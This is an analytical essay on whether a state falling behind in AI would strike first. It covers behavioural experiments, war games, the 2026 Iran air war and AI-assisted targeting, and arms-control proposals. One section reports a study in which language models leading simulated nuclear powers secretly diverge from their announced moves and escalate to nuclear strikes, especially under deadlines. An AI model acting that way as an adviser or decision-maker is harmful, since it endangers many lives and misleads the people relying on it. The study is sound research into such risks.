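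The declining player should attack in the first period only if the game is likely to continue. In that case, attacking is worth $2.13 on average and waiting is worth at most $1.56. When the game is likely to stop, attacking is worth $0.80 and waiting up to $1.07. The same effect makes patient states more willing to fight in the formal models.

Each student faced 11 opponents and then played the whole series again. In the second series, declining players attacked 63% of the time when the expected future was long and 51% when it was short, a difference that might be due to chance. The difference was much clearer after generous offers (at least 70 cents), at 61% against 35%. In the first series, the overall rates were almost identical (54% and 55%), although a gap had already appeared after generous offers. Students seem to have learned the logic of preventive war through practice. A head of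 government may face such a decision only once, without practice, though advisers and staff studies might partly make up for that inexperience.

*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two later experiments on how people react to changes in bargaining power. These added a measure of skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Emotion presumably matters more in a real crisis than in a laboratory.

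The subjects were students, not government leaders, and Abbink and colleagues concede that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. Tingley sees no clear reason why other people would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. A bigger difference between the experiments and real decisions is that the students knew the exact odds, while governments argue about them. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people who accept the premises of preventive war often act on them, but they don't test whether a government would accept those premises about a rival's AI.

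### Attacking out of fear alone

In *Preemptive strike* (2013), Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi designed a game with no shift in power and no profit from attacking. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with a red button on the screen. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes the payoffs in a later run with 176 people. Each player starts with 1,000 yen, then worth about $9, and has 30 seconds to decide whether to press the button. If neither does, both keep their 1,000 yen. If one does, that player pays 100 yen and the other loses 500, and any later press has no effect.

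Both players do best if neither presses the button, so pressing it makes sense only for a player who fears the other will. A needless attack costs 100 yen (W), and being attacked costs 400 yen more than attacking first (L). Under the rule for acting on an uncertain warning, q > W/(W + L), a player who is sure of being quicker should press if the chance of an attack (q) is above 100/500, or 20%.

Simunovic and colleagues found that a significant proportion of players attacked. Players divided into arbitrary groups attacked members of their own group as readily as outsiders. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiments, Simunovic stresses that the players had no good reason to expect an attack. Their fear could still be justified, because a player who expects many others to panic is right to attack first.

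In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) ran a harsher version in which the slower player lost everything. The 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students each made three decisions, one against a player from each country. An American who pressed first kept $12 of a possible $14, so pressing earned more on average if the risk of attack was above one in seven.

Nationality affected whom students attacked, although arbitrary group membership had not. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, and students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive attacked more. In a second experiment, 127 American adults first watched real CNN interviews about economic ties with China. A more positive version made them less likely to attack Chinese players, and a more negative version made them more likely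 to do so.

The researchers also checked why people attacked. They let anyone who had pressed the red button switch to a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount. A player who attacked out of fear could accept the blue button because it removed the danger, but one who wanted to hurt the other player would stay with red. Most attacks turned out to be defensive. Attacking out of fear is the mechanism that worries Fearon most in a nuclear crisis.

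Larger or stronger players are not necessarily less likely to attack. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had both individuals and groups of three play. Groups of three facing one person attacked most often. The researchers had expected the most attacks from people who faced a group, since groups seem more threatening. One explanation they discuss for the result is that the two sides' attacks were not equally effective.

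The red button gives an extreme first-strike advantage, because one press disarms the other player completely. But both players have the same 30 seconds, so these experiments don't show how a slower player would treat a faster one. A researcher could easily test that by making one player's button work ten seconds before the other's. If the slower player knew about the delay, they would know that pressing as early as they could wouldn't protect them from an opponent who pressed during those ten seconds, and the faster player would have less to fear. Unequal speed might then lead to fewer attacks than equal speed does, unless the faster player expected the slower one to do something desperate.

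### Expert war games about an AI race

Experts know more than students about how governments handle intelligence and which military options exist. The most relevant war game is probably RAND's Breakwater, which RAND described in April 2026 as simulating American and Chinese decisions under uncertainty about AI progress. It is well suited to studying early attack because each side has to act without knowing how far the other has got. RAND does not appear to have published a count of how often players attacked early, and no such count seems to have been published for other expert games about an AI race.

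RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises six runs of "Two Moonshots", a scenario from a related series called the Day After AGI exercises. Guided by a simulated national security adviser, participants discuss a crisis, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the American president. According to Rich Girven, who has written about the exercises, the players learn that China has announced a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already succeeded and makes an urgent request to Washington.

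If the company is right, the United States has a monopoly on AGI that might last about a year. Burdette and Demelash thought a preventive attack was most likely in a similar situation, so the scenario is well suited to studying one. But it is a poor test of how the lagging state would behave, because the players advise the American president and nobody has to decide for China whether to attack before its position gets worse.

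Girven calls the exercises a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI, and sometimes falter. This is a reasonable description of the discussions, which can reveal options or misunderstandings that a planner had missed. But a group's recommendation also depends on who takes part, how the facilitator leads the conversation and which options the staff present. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often groups would recommend an attack. Even if 39% of all such groups would recommend one, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the six did.

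### AI models with and without a deadline

AI models can play many more games than experts can. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. Each then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The more aggressive side gained territory each turn, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also built in accidents, which sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen.

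In nine open-ended games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory would win. Payne scored the actions on a scale hidden from the models, on which 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The wins below exclude games between copies of the same model.

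| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The other two models were about equally aggressive in both kinds of game. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 but lost all three with a deadline, which is the main reason it won less often under a deadline. The evidence that deadlines cause escalation therefore comes from one model, though it is unlikely to be pure luck. All six of GPT-5.2's wins against other models came in games with a deadline, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against them.

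In one scenario, two states compete for mineral deposits, and the state holding more territory after turn 15 gets all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities with nuclear attack and won. A leading state that judges a lagging rival by its past restraint could make the same mistake if the rival thinks its last chance has come.

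This comparison is the closest available test of a closing window, but it has serious problems. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the scenario therefore cannot be fully separated. The deadline scenarios also had more alarming instructions. One said that whoever struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Another said that defeat would destroy the government and that "all options must be considered".

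All three all-out nuclear attacks took place under these two sets of instructions. Two came on turns 4 and 5 of a 15-turn game, well before the deadline, so fear of the enemy's first strike probably explains them better than lack of time. Only Gemini chose such an attack deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme nuclear options, which simulated accidents turned into all-out attacks.

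A deadline also differs from a decline in power. When a game stops at a fixed turn, a nuclear strike on that turn brings no later retaliation, so a losing player loses little by launching one. A real state has to live with what follows its attack. A player facing a deadline can also wait until the last turn and surprise its opponent, while a state whose odds are falling has a reason to attack now.

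Payne's scenarios about a rising and a declining power are closer to the preventive case, but they were open-ended. In all of these games, he found the models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. However, Claude noted that the scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so the models were partly repeating their instructions. GPT-5.2 stayed fairly restrained in these games and lost all three that it played against other models. The declining side also did not weaken over time, because forces shrank only through fighting. A better test would give the same models one scenario in three versions: with steady odds, with a deadline, and with odds that fall every turn. Payne notes that models could play thousands of games, which would also solve the problem of small samples.

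Even then, the results might be weak evidence of how human governments would act. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. American leaders, by contrast, let several windows close without attacking. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or may have absorbed Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. He loosely modelled his fictional states on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union, which could have led the models to draw on such writing.

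Earlier simulations had raised similar doubts. As Payne recounts, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

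Payne's results matter more directly for governments that use such models as advisers. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have found it cautious, perhaps too cautious, but could have received very different advice if it then consulted the model when time was running out. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so a government would need to repeat the comparison with any model it planned to use.

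## What the 2026 Iran war shows about AI-enabled tempo

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air war against Iran, eight months after their shorter attack on its nuclear programme. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, American forces had never before used AI to select targets on such a scale. The war provides real figures for how quickly an AI-assisted force can strike and how long it can keep going, and it shows how a much slower opponent responded. It is not an example of a state striking early because it was behind, since the faster side attacked first.

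### From sensor to strike

American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence about possible targets with information about the forces that could hit them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the system using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike goes through roughly these steps:

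1. The system collects satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, was using 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models pick out possible targets and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. The software suggests which units could strike the target, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
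5. An officer authorises the strike or passes it to someone else for approval.
6. Staff watch the result through drones and other sensors, and the system can update the target list.

Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system during the war. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. On 4 March, in the war's first week, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. A Pentagon official later complained that the department had depended on a single AI vendor. Endurance can therefore depend on software suppliers as well as missiles.

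People still decide whether a label is right and whether to strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that it is unclear how closely they supervised the software in Iran. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. At that rate, 20 people on duty around the clock could still give each target 29 minutes of one person's time. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports a more ambitious American goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The same 20 people would then have 72 seconds for each decision.

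### From 1,000 targets a day to 340

The White House said on 8 April that American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare. That averages about 340 a day, but earlier counts show that the pace varied a lot. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reported nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* used his figure to estimate the cost of the war's opening days. Central Command claimed strikes on 5,000 targets in the first ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the total for 23 March.

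| Period | Total targets by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 320 |
| To the end of day 10 | Over 5,000 | 510 |
| Day 11 to 23 March | Over 10,000 | 360 |
| 24 March to day 38 | Over 13,000 | 210 |

The averages are approximate because the totals are rounded. They also leave out Israel, which hit over 750 targets of its own in the first 24 hours. By day 14 the two countries had together hit over 15,000 targets, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimates that Israel accounted for more than half.

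The first day was unusual because Central Command was working through a target list it had prepared long before the war. The figure of 1,000 is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Maven or its users can find new targets.

In the following days, the main limit on the pace of strikes was probably the high cost of munitions. American forces relied at first on long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk, which cost around $3.5 million each. Hitting 400 targets a day with one missile per target would cost $1.4 billion. Once American forces had damaged Iran's air defences, their aircraft could fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each, so hitting the same 400 targets would cost less than $40 million. The pace picked up between days 7 and 10.

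The navy still fired more than 850 Tomahawks in the first four weeks, according to a Washington Post report cited in CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury*. The 2003 invasion of Iraq used 802. Stars and Stripes (2026) notes that some Pentagon officials were worried about how quickly the navy was using up the missiles. Yet even if each one hit a different target, Tomahawks accounted for less than a tenth of the targets American forces struck in that time.

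After day 10 the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this to the need to maintain aircraft and rest crews, and adds that planners were probably exhausting their original target list. Somebody has to find each new target, confirm what it is and plan the attack. AI should help most with this work, but it can't create targets that are worth hitting.

By July, US forces were running short of targets. Cooper told Washington that his forces had hit most of those designated for a two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, according to an Axios report summarised in Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). About 20% of the targets for the original operation remained, but attacking them would have meant returning to full-scale war. A force that hits targets four times as fast runs out of them in a quarter of the time, unless the enemy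 keeps producing more.

### How much of the speed came from AI

CSIS's explainer calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't show how CSIS made the comparison.

| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a team of over 2,000 | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 | Staff needed |
| Language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | An anonymous intelligence official | Speed of targeting work |
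| Work that took hours or days now takes seconds | Admiral Cooper | Some staff processes |
| A delay of 20 to 30 minutes fell to two or three seconds | Lieutenant General Michael Conley | Intelligence reaching the cockpit |
| The time from detection to strike fell from hours to seconds | Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive | The whole sequence |

Only Karp's claim covers the whole sequence, and his company sells the system. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Palantir and the Pentagon both declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran. The two commanders' claims, described in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, are official but cover only parts of the process. The exercise result is more informative because it compares Maven with a real targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war, but needing a hundredth of the staff does not mean striking a hundred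 times as fast.

Suppose a strike takes two hours to plan, and aircraft then need four hours to arm, take off and reach the target. If software cuts the planning to ten seconds, the whole strike takes about four hours instead of six, which is only 1.5 times as fast. If an armed aircraft is already circling ten minutes away, the same software cuts the total from 130 minutes to about ten, which is 13 times as fast. AI should therefore matter most against mobile targets, such as missile launchers, when the attacker can keep armed aircraft nearby.

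The size of the force is the other obvious explanation for the number of strikes. Central Command described it as the largest regional concentration of American firepower in a generation, and Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that it included close to 300 fighters. By 23 March American forces had made over 10,000 combat flights and hit over 10,000 targets, or about one target per flight. With half the aircraft, they would presumably have hit far fewer targets, even with Maven's recommendations. AI probably helped a fairly small staff keep a very large air force busy, but nobody has published a comparison showing how much slower the campaign would have been without it.

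Speed is also no evidence of accuracy. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS says the system has improved a great deal since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, so these figures are probably out of date.

### The school in Minab

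On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at over 170.

The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that an American military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the computer systems involved didn't share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.

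Haste seems to have contributed. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software contained warnings about old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Egypt Independent, which carried CNN's reporting, describes a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

It is less clear whether AI contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blamed people, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. RUSI also attributes the strike to human error, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking the target or planning the attack. But Klare writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not properly supervised. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

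If CNN's sources are right, part of the first day's tempo came from skipping checks instead of doing them faster. Even if mistakes affected only 0.5% of targets, there would be five on the first day and 65 over the 38 days. In a war between nuclear powers, one such mistake could destroy an early-warning radar and convince its owner that a nuclear attack had begun.

### Why Iran might have waited

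Iran had good reason to expect an attack, because the United States and Israel had bombed it the year before and American forces were gathering nearby. Counts of strikes and missiles can't show whether Iran's leaders seriously considered attacking first, because that depends on what they said in private. But the earlier models suggest why they might have rejected the idea.

Under the rule for acting on an uncertain warning, a state should strike first only if q > W/(W + L), where q is the probability that war is coming, W is the loss from a needless war, and L is the extra loss from letting the enemy go first. An Iranian first strike might have damaged some bases and aircraft, but it could hardly have stopped a force of that size, so L was small. If W was 100 and L was 5, Iran should have attacked only if it was more than 95% sure that war was coming.

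Iran waited, and the first day's strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But L includes only the losses that Iran could have avoided by attacking first. An Iranian missile attack would probably not have saved him, so Iran was in much the same position as a laggard with no usable option.

Iran was also still able to retaliate after the opening strikes. According to CSIS, it had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles by day 4. If its leaders had expected to be able to retaliate, they had less reason to fire first.

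### Retaliation and endurance

SETA, a Turkish research institute, estimates that Iran launched 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first few days of the war, about a quarter of the 2,500 that the Israeli military thought it had. Even at the lower rate that CSIS estimates, 500 in four days, Iran would have run out in about 20 days. But launches fell sharply after day 4. CSIS suggests that American and Israeli attacks had destroyed missiles and launchers and disrupted Iran's chain of command, and that Iran may also have been saving the missiles it had left. Only rationing would show that Iran planned to outlast its attackers, but all three would make the remaining missiles last longer.

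Iran aimed many of its missiles and drones at the Gulf's economy. Nearly 70% of those that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for specific oil facilities. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is exported. It could do this without matching American tempo, because a few attacks on tankers can keep many others in port.

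Evidence that Iran hid or dispersed its forces is weaker. Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) claims that American strike footage shows attacks on decoys, abandoned boats and empty crates. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a motive to say so, although Cooper's shortage of targets makes the claim more believable. If the claim is even partly true, the American totals include targets of no military value.

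The attackers also struggled with endurance. Gulf states reported shooting down 80 to 90% of incoming missiles and drones, but their interceptors were running low after three weeks. By July, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had privately warned that shortages could make it harder to protect American troops and allies. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) lists Patriot and THAAD interceptors among the depleted stocks, along with Tomahawks. American endurance was therefore limited partly by the supply of interceptors, which faster targeting could have preserved only by destroying more Iranian launchers before they fired.

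A fragile ceasefire was in place by July. Associated Press' *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026) reports that Iran said it had closed the strait again and that the United States resumed strikes. President Trump paused the strikes after about two weeks, while Oman tried to arrange a deal. On 4 December, more than nine months after the war began, Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

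Iran had therefore outlasted the opening campaign, but it had not won. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. It also said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait in recent months. Other states that lag in AI could draw opposite lessons. They might conclude that a country can survive a very fast attack if it has enough missiles and a way to hurt the world economy. Or they might respond to Khamenei's death on the first day by giving local commanders authority to fire, which would make an accidental war more likely.

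### Data centres as targets

A state that is behind might also try to slow its rival by attacking the computers that run its targeting software. RUSI reports that Amazon's cloud business hosts Maven. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals.

An attack on a commercial data centre in the Gulf would not by itself show that Iran was trying to slow American strikes. Maven runs on classified networks, and a damaged site might have been serving banks or government offices. Iran could have attacked it for the same reason it attacked oil facilities, to make the war expensive for America's partners. Showing an effect on tempo would require evidence that the site was running military software and that targeting slowed after the attack.

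### Speed and the decision to attack

The war may offer a clearer warning about states that lead in AI than about those that lag behind. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not bear this out.

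In Powell's model, expecting a short war makes an attack easier to justify. Cooper said American forces had achieved their military objectives in under 40 days, but the confrontation has lasted about seven times as long. A government that judged the burden of the war from those 40 days would have badly underestimated it. But Feldstein was judging in hindsight, and the remark doesn't show that the United States attacked because it had Maven. The United States had attacked Iran the year before, and their dispute over Iran's nuclear programme began long before Maven existed.

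### Launchers that survived

The Israeli military reported that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by day 16. That is equivalent to disabling about 7% of the remaining launchers each day. At that rate, Iran would still have had 93% of its launchers after the first day, and disabling 99% would have taken two months. The attackers probably disabled more than that at the beginning, when they had the most targets. Even so, two of the world's best air forces, with help from AI, left nearly a third of the launchers working after more than two weeks.

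That was a considerable success for a conventional campaign, but the same result would be a disaster in an attack on a nuclear power. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack, and Just Security describes American control of the air as so complete that aircraft could strike "with relative impunity". Chinese or Russian launchers would be much harder to hunt because working air defences would protect them, and both countries would also have submarines in reserve. On the other hand, the Iranian launchers were only one of many kinds of target, while an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival would concentrate on its nuclear forces.

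The war is an even poorer guide to how such a rival would behave if it were falling behind. Iran could not stop the American campaign by attacking first, but China might disable American forces near Taiwan that way, as in Fearon's example. China would have more to gain from an early conventional strike than Iran did. It would also have its own AI-assisted targeting, and it could fall back on its nuclear weapons if it chose to wait.

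## Proposals for removing the incentive to strike early

Burdette and Demelash's four variables suggest that a laggard has less reason to attack early if it expects to lose less power, if it doubts that the leader will exploit its strength, if an attack would achieve little, or if attacking would do the laggard too much harm. Arms agreements reduce the expected loss of power, promises of restraint address the leader's intentions, and better-protected forces and data centres make attacks less useful. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction instead leaves the laggard's incentive in place and relies on it to frighten the leader into slowing down.

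### Trading away future power

Fearon suggested in 1995 that a rising state might avoid war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Chadefaux turned this suggestion into a proof. He begins with the ordinary commitment problem, in a two-period game where two states share a territory worth 1 per period. In each period the leader proposes a division, and the laggard either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory until the game ends, and each side bears a one-time cost.

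Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance next period. Let c be the laggard's cost of fighting and δ its discount factor. The leader can offer the whole territory today, but next period it will offer only what the laggard could get by fighting, which is 1 − p₂ − c. If both states value every piece of territory equally, the laggard attacks today when

p₂ > [(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c]/δ.

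Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.95, the loss from fighting c is 0.1, and the leader's current chance of winning a war p₁ is 0.3. The laggard then attacks now if the leader's chance of winning will later exceed 62%. If that chance will rise to 80%, for example, the laggard expects a payoff of 1.265 from fighting now and at most 1.095 from peace.

Chadefaux then lets the two states bargain over resources as well as territory. Resources here are things like weapons and troop positions, which decide who would win a war but have no other value.

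1. The odds change smoothly with each side's share of the resources, from certain defeat with none to certain victory with all of them.
2. The leader can therefore give up just enough to bring p₂ down to a level at which the laggard prefers peace.
3. War wastes value, so the leader also does better under this deal than by fighting.
4. The laggard doesn't have to trust a promise about next period, because the leader will be too weak to demand more.

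In the example, a leader with the same war costs and discount factor expects a payoff of 0.485 from war. If it limits its future chance of winning to 62%, it can keep the peace and get 0.685. This holds however large or fast the shift would otherwise be, so when a power shift leads to war, something must have prevented this trade or made it not worthwhile.

States have traded away military power before. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up its chance to build the world's strongest fleet, and the agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. These cases are evidence that governments bargain over power, but not that they would have fought otherwise. The treaty's naval limits didn't last. Japan,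 which had also signed, was secretly expanding its fleet by 1937.

Chadefaux gives several conditions under which the trade fails. Some capabilities are hard to divide. A state's first nuclear weapon, for example, may change the balance so abruptly that the state can offer only too much or too little. Concessions to one rival can also leave a state exposed to another. Domestic politics can make concessions difficult. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, whose signature on a later naval agreement had angered nationalists. A new government may also resume the build-up its predecessor gave up.

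The hardest case is a source of power that the state also wants for its own sake, such as economic growth. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. Fearon found in 1996 that bargaining can still work here, but Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both states valuing the future equally. A less patient rising state may refuse to give up enough now to satisfy a declining state that cares a lot about the future. Chadefaux tentatively suggests that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. China and the United States would be such a pair if China fell behind in AI. But Chadefaux acknowledges that nobody can observe how patient a government is.

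### Can a state trade away AI tempo?

AI meets several of these conditions for failure. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe emphasise how hard it is to tell military from civilian use. An inspector can recognise a battleship, but a data centre used to plan air strikes may look the same from outside as one used to schedule deliveries. To tell them apart, the inspector might need access to the software, which could reveal how the military system works and how to defeat it.

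AI concessions are also easy to reverse. Replacing a scrapped battleship takes years, so a rival can count on the reduction, but a country that deletes a targeting model could keep a copy and reinstall it in an afternoon. If B agreed to use only a tenth of its computing power for military planning, it could switch the rest over on the first day of a war. Chadefaux's fourth step depends on the leader being weaker next period, which this kind of concession doesn't guarantee.

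The leader could instead give up some of the material strength that it combines with AI. Chadefaux points out that immaterial strengths such as knowledge matter mostly in combination with material ones, and suggests modelling power as MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material strength and I is immaterial strength. In the hypothetical case of neighbour B, a new system raises B's tempo from one cycle a day to four. If I is measured by tempo and a is 0.5, B's power doubles. B could cancel this gain by cutting its long-range missiles from 3,000 to 750, which inspectors could count. If material strength matters more and a is 0.8, a cut to about 2,120 would be enough.

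The two governments would argue about the value of *a*, and each would have a reason to misstate it. B might also need the missiles against a third country. Still, an agreement on missiles, launchers or their distance from the border looks more practical than one on the speed of software. Such an agreement would help much less with transformative AI, which might help its owner invent weapons that no existing agreement covers.

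Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The European Coal and Steel Community, which Chadefaux describes as partly an institutionalised cartel, suggests how such a cartel might work. In 1951 France, West Germany and other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. It couldn't use force to stop a member from rearming, but it could monitor production, impose fines and give early warning of cheating. Germany's economy could keep growing while France could see how German steel was being used.

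Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to coal and steel, since a few companies make most of them and they are much easier to count than algorithms. But West Germany was a defeated country with strong reasons to cooperate. Under a similar arrangement for chips, the United States would have to share control of an industry in which it leads, and China would have to let outsiders inspect an industry that it is trying to make independent.

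### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't negotiate away the advantage, they might threaten to destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. According to Delaney, they expect these states to respond with cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state has little reason to seek dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

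Suppose the leader would gain 100 from a successful bid and lose 50 if the laggard sabotaged it, which happens with probability s. The leader can expect to gain from a bid only if 100(1 − s) is greater than 50s, so the threat of sabotage should deter it when s is above two-thirds. This resembles Debs and Monteiro's result that a state won't start a weapons programme if its rival is likely enough to notice.

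The comparison also shows a weakness in the theory. A laggard has to recognise a bid for dominance among many ordinary AI projects. If one large project in ten were such a bid, and the laggard's spies flagged 80% of the bids but also 20% of the harmless projects, they would flag 8 bids and 18 harmless projects out of every 100. That means 69% of the suspects would be harmless. A laggard that attacked every suspect would mostly be sabotaging harmless projects. It would also weaken its own threat, because a leader that expects attacks whatever it does gains less by holding back.

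Unclear red lines strengthen the incentive to strike early. Nuclear powers can recognize a nuclear explosion, but states have not agreed on when a large AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A lagging state that sets the line low may have to attack every year, while one that sets it high may notice the bid too late. The leading state can also advance in steps that are each too small to justify a confrontation, even if together they would.

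These threats also risk escalation. A threat to cut a power cable is believable but may not stop the project for long, while a threat to bomb hundreds of sites might stop it but could start a nuclear war. In the nuclear standoff, each side deters an attack on itself. Here, the state that is behind has to threaten to attack first over something its rival is building. If the threat fails, carrying it out would be the early attack that the theory is meant to prevent.

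In a defence of the theory, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) wrote of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". If that is true, critics who point to blurry red lines haven't offered anything better, because a state that has fallen behind and can't rely on promises will consider sabotage whether or not the practice has a name. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes the line and objects that it overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

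### Planning to strike China's data centres

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has considered what the United States should do if it is the one that falls behind. In its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes asks how China and the United States would compete if AGI arrived, without predicting whether it will. He doesn't expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, because the country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and that might sometimes prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI the way it is in Silicon Valley.

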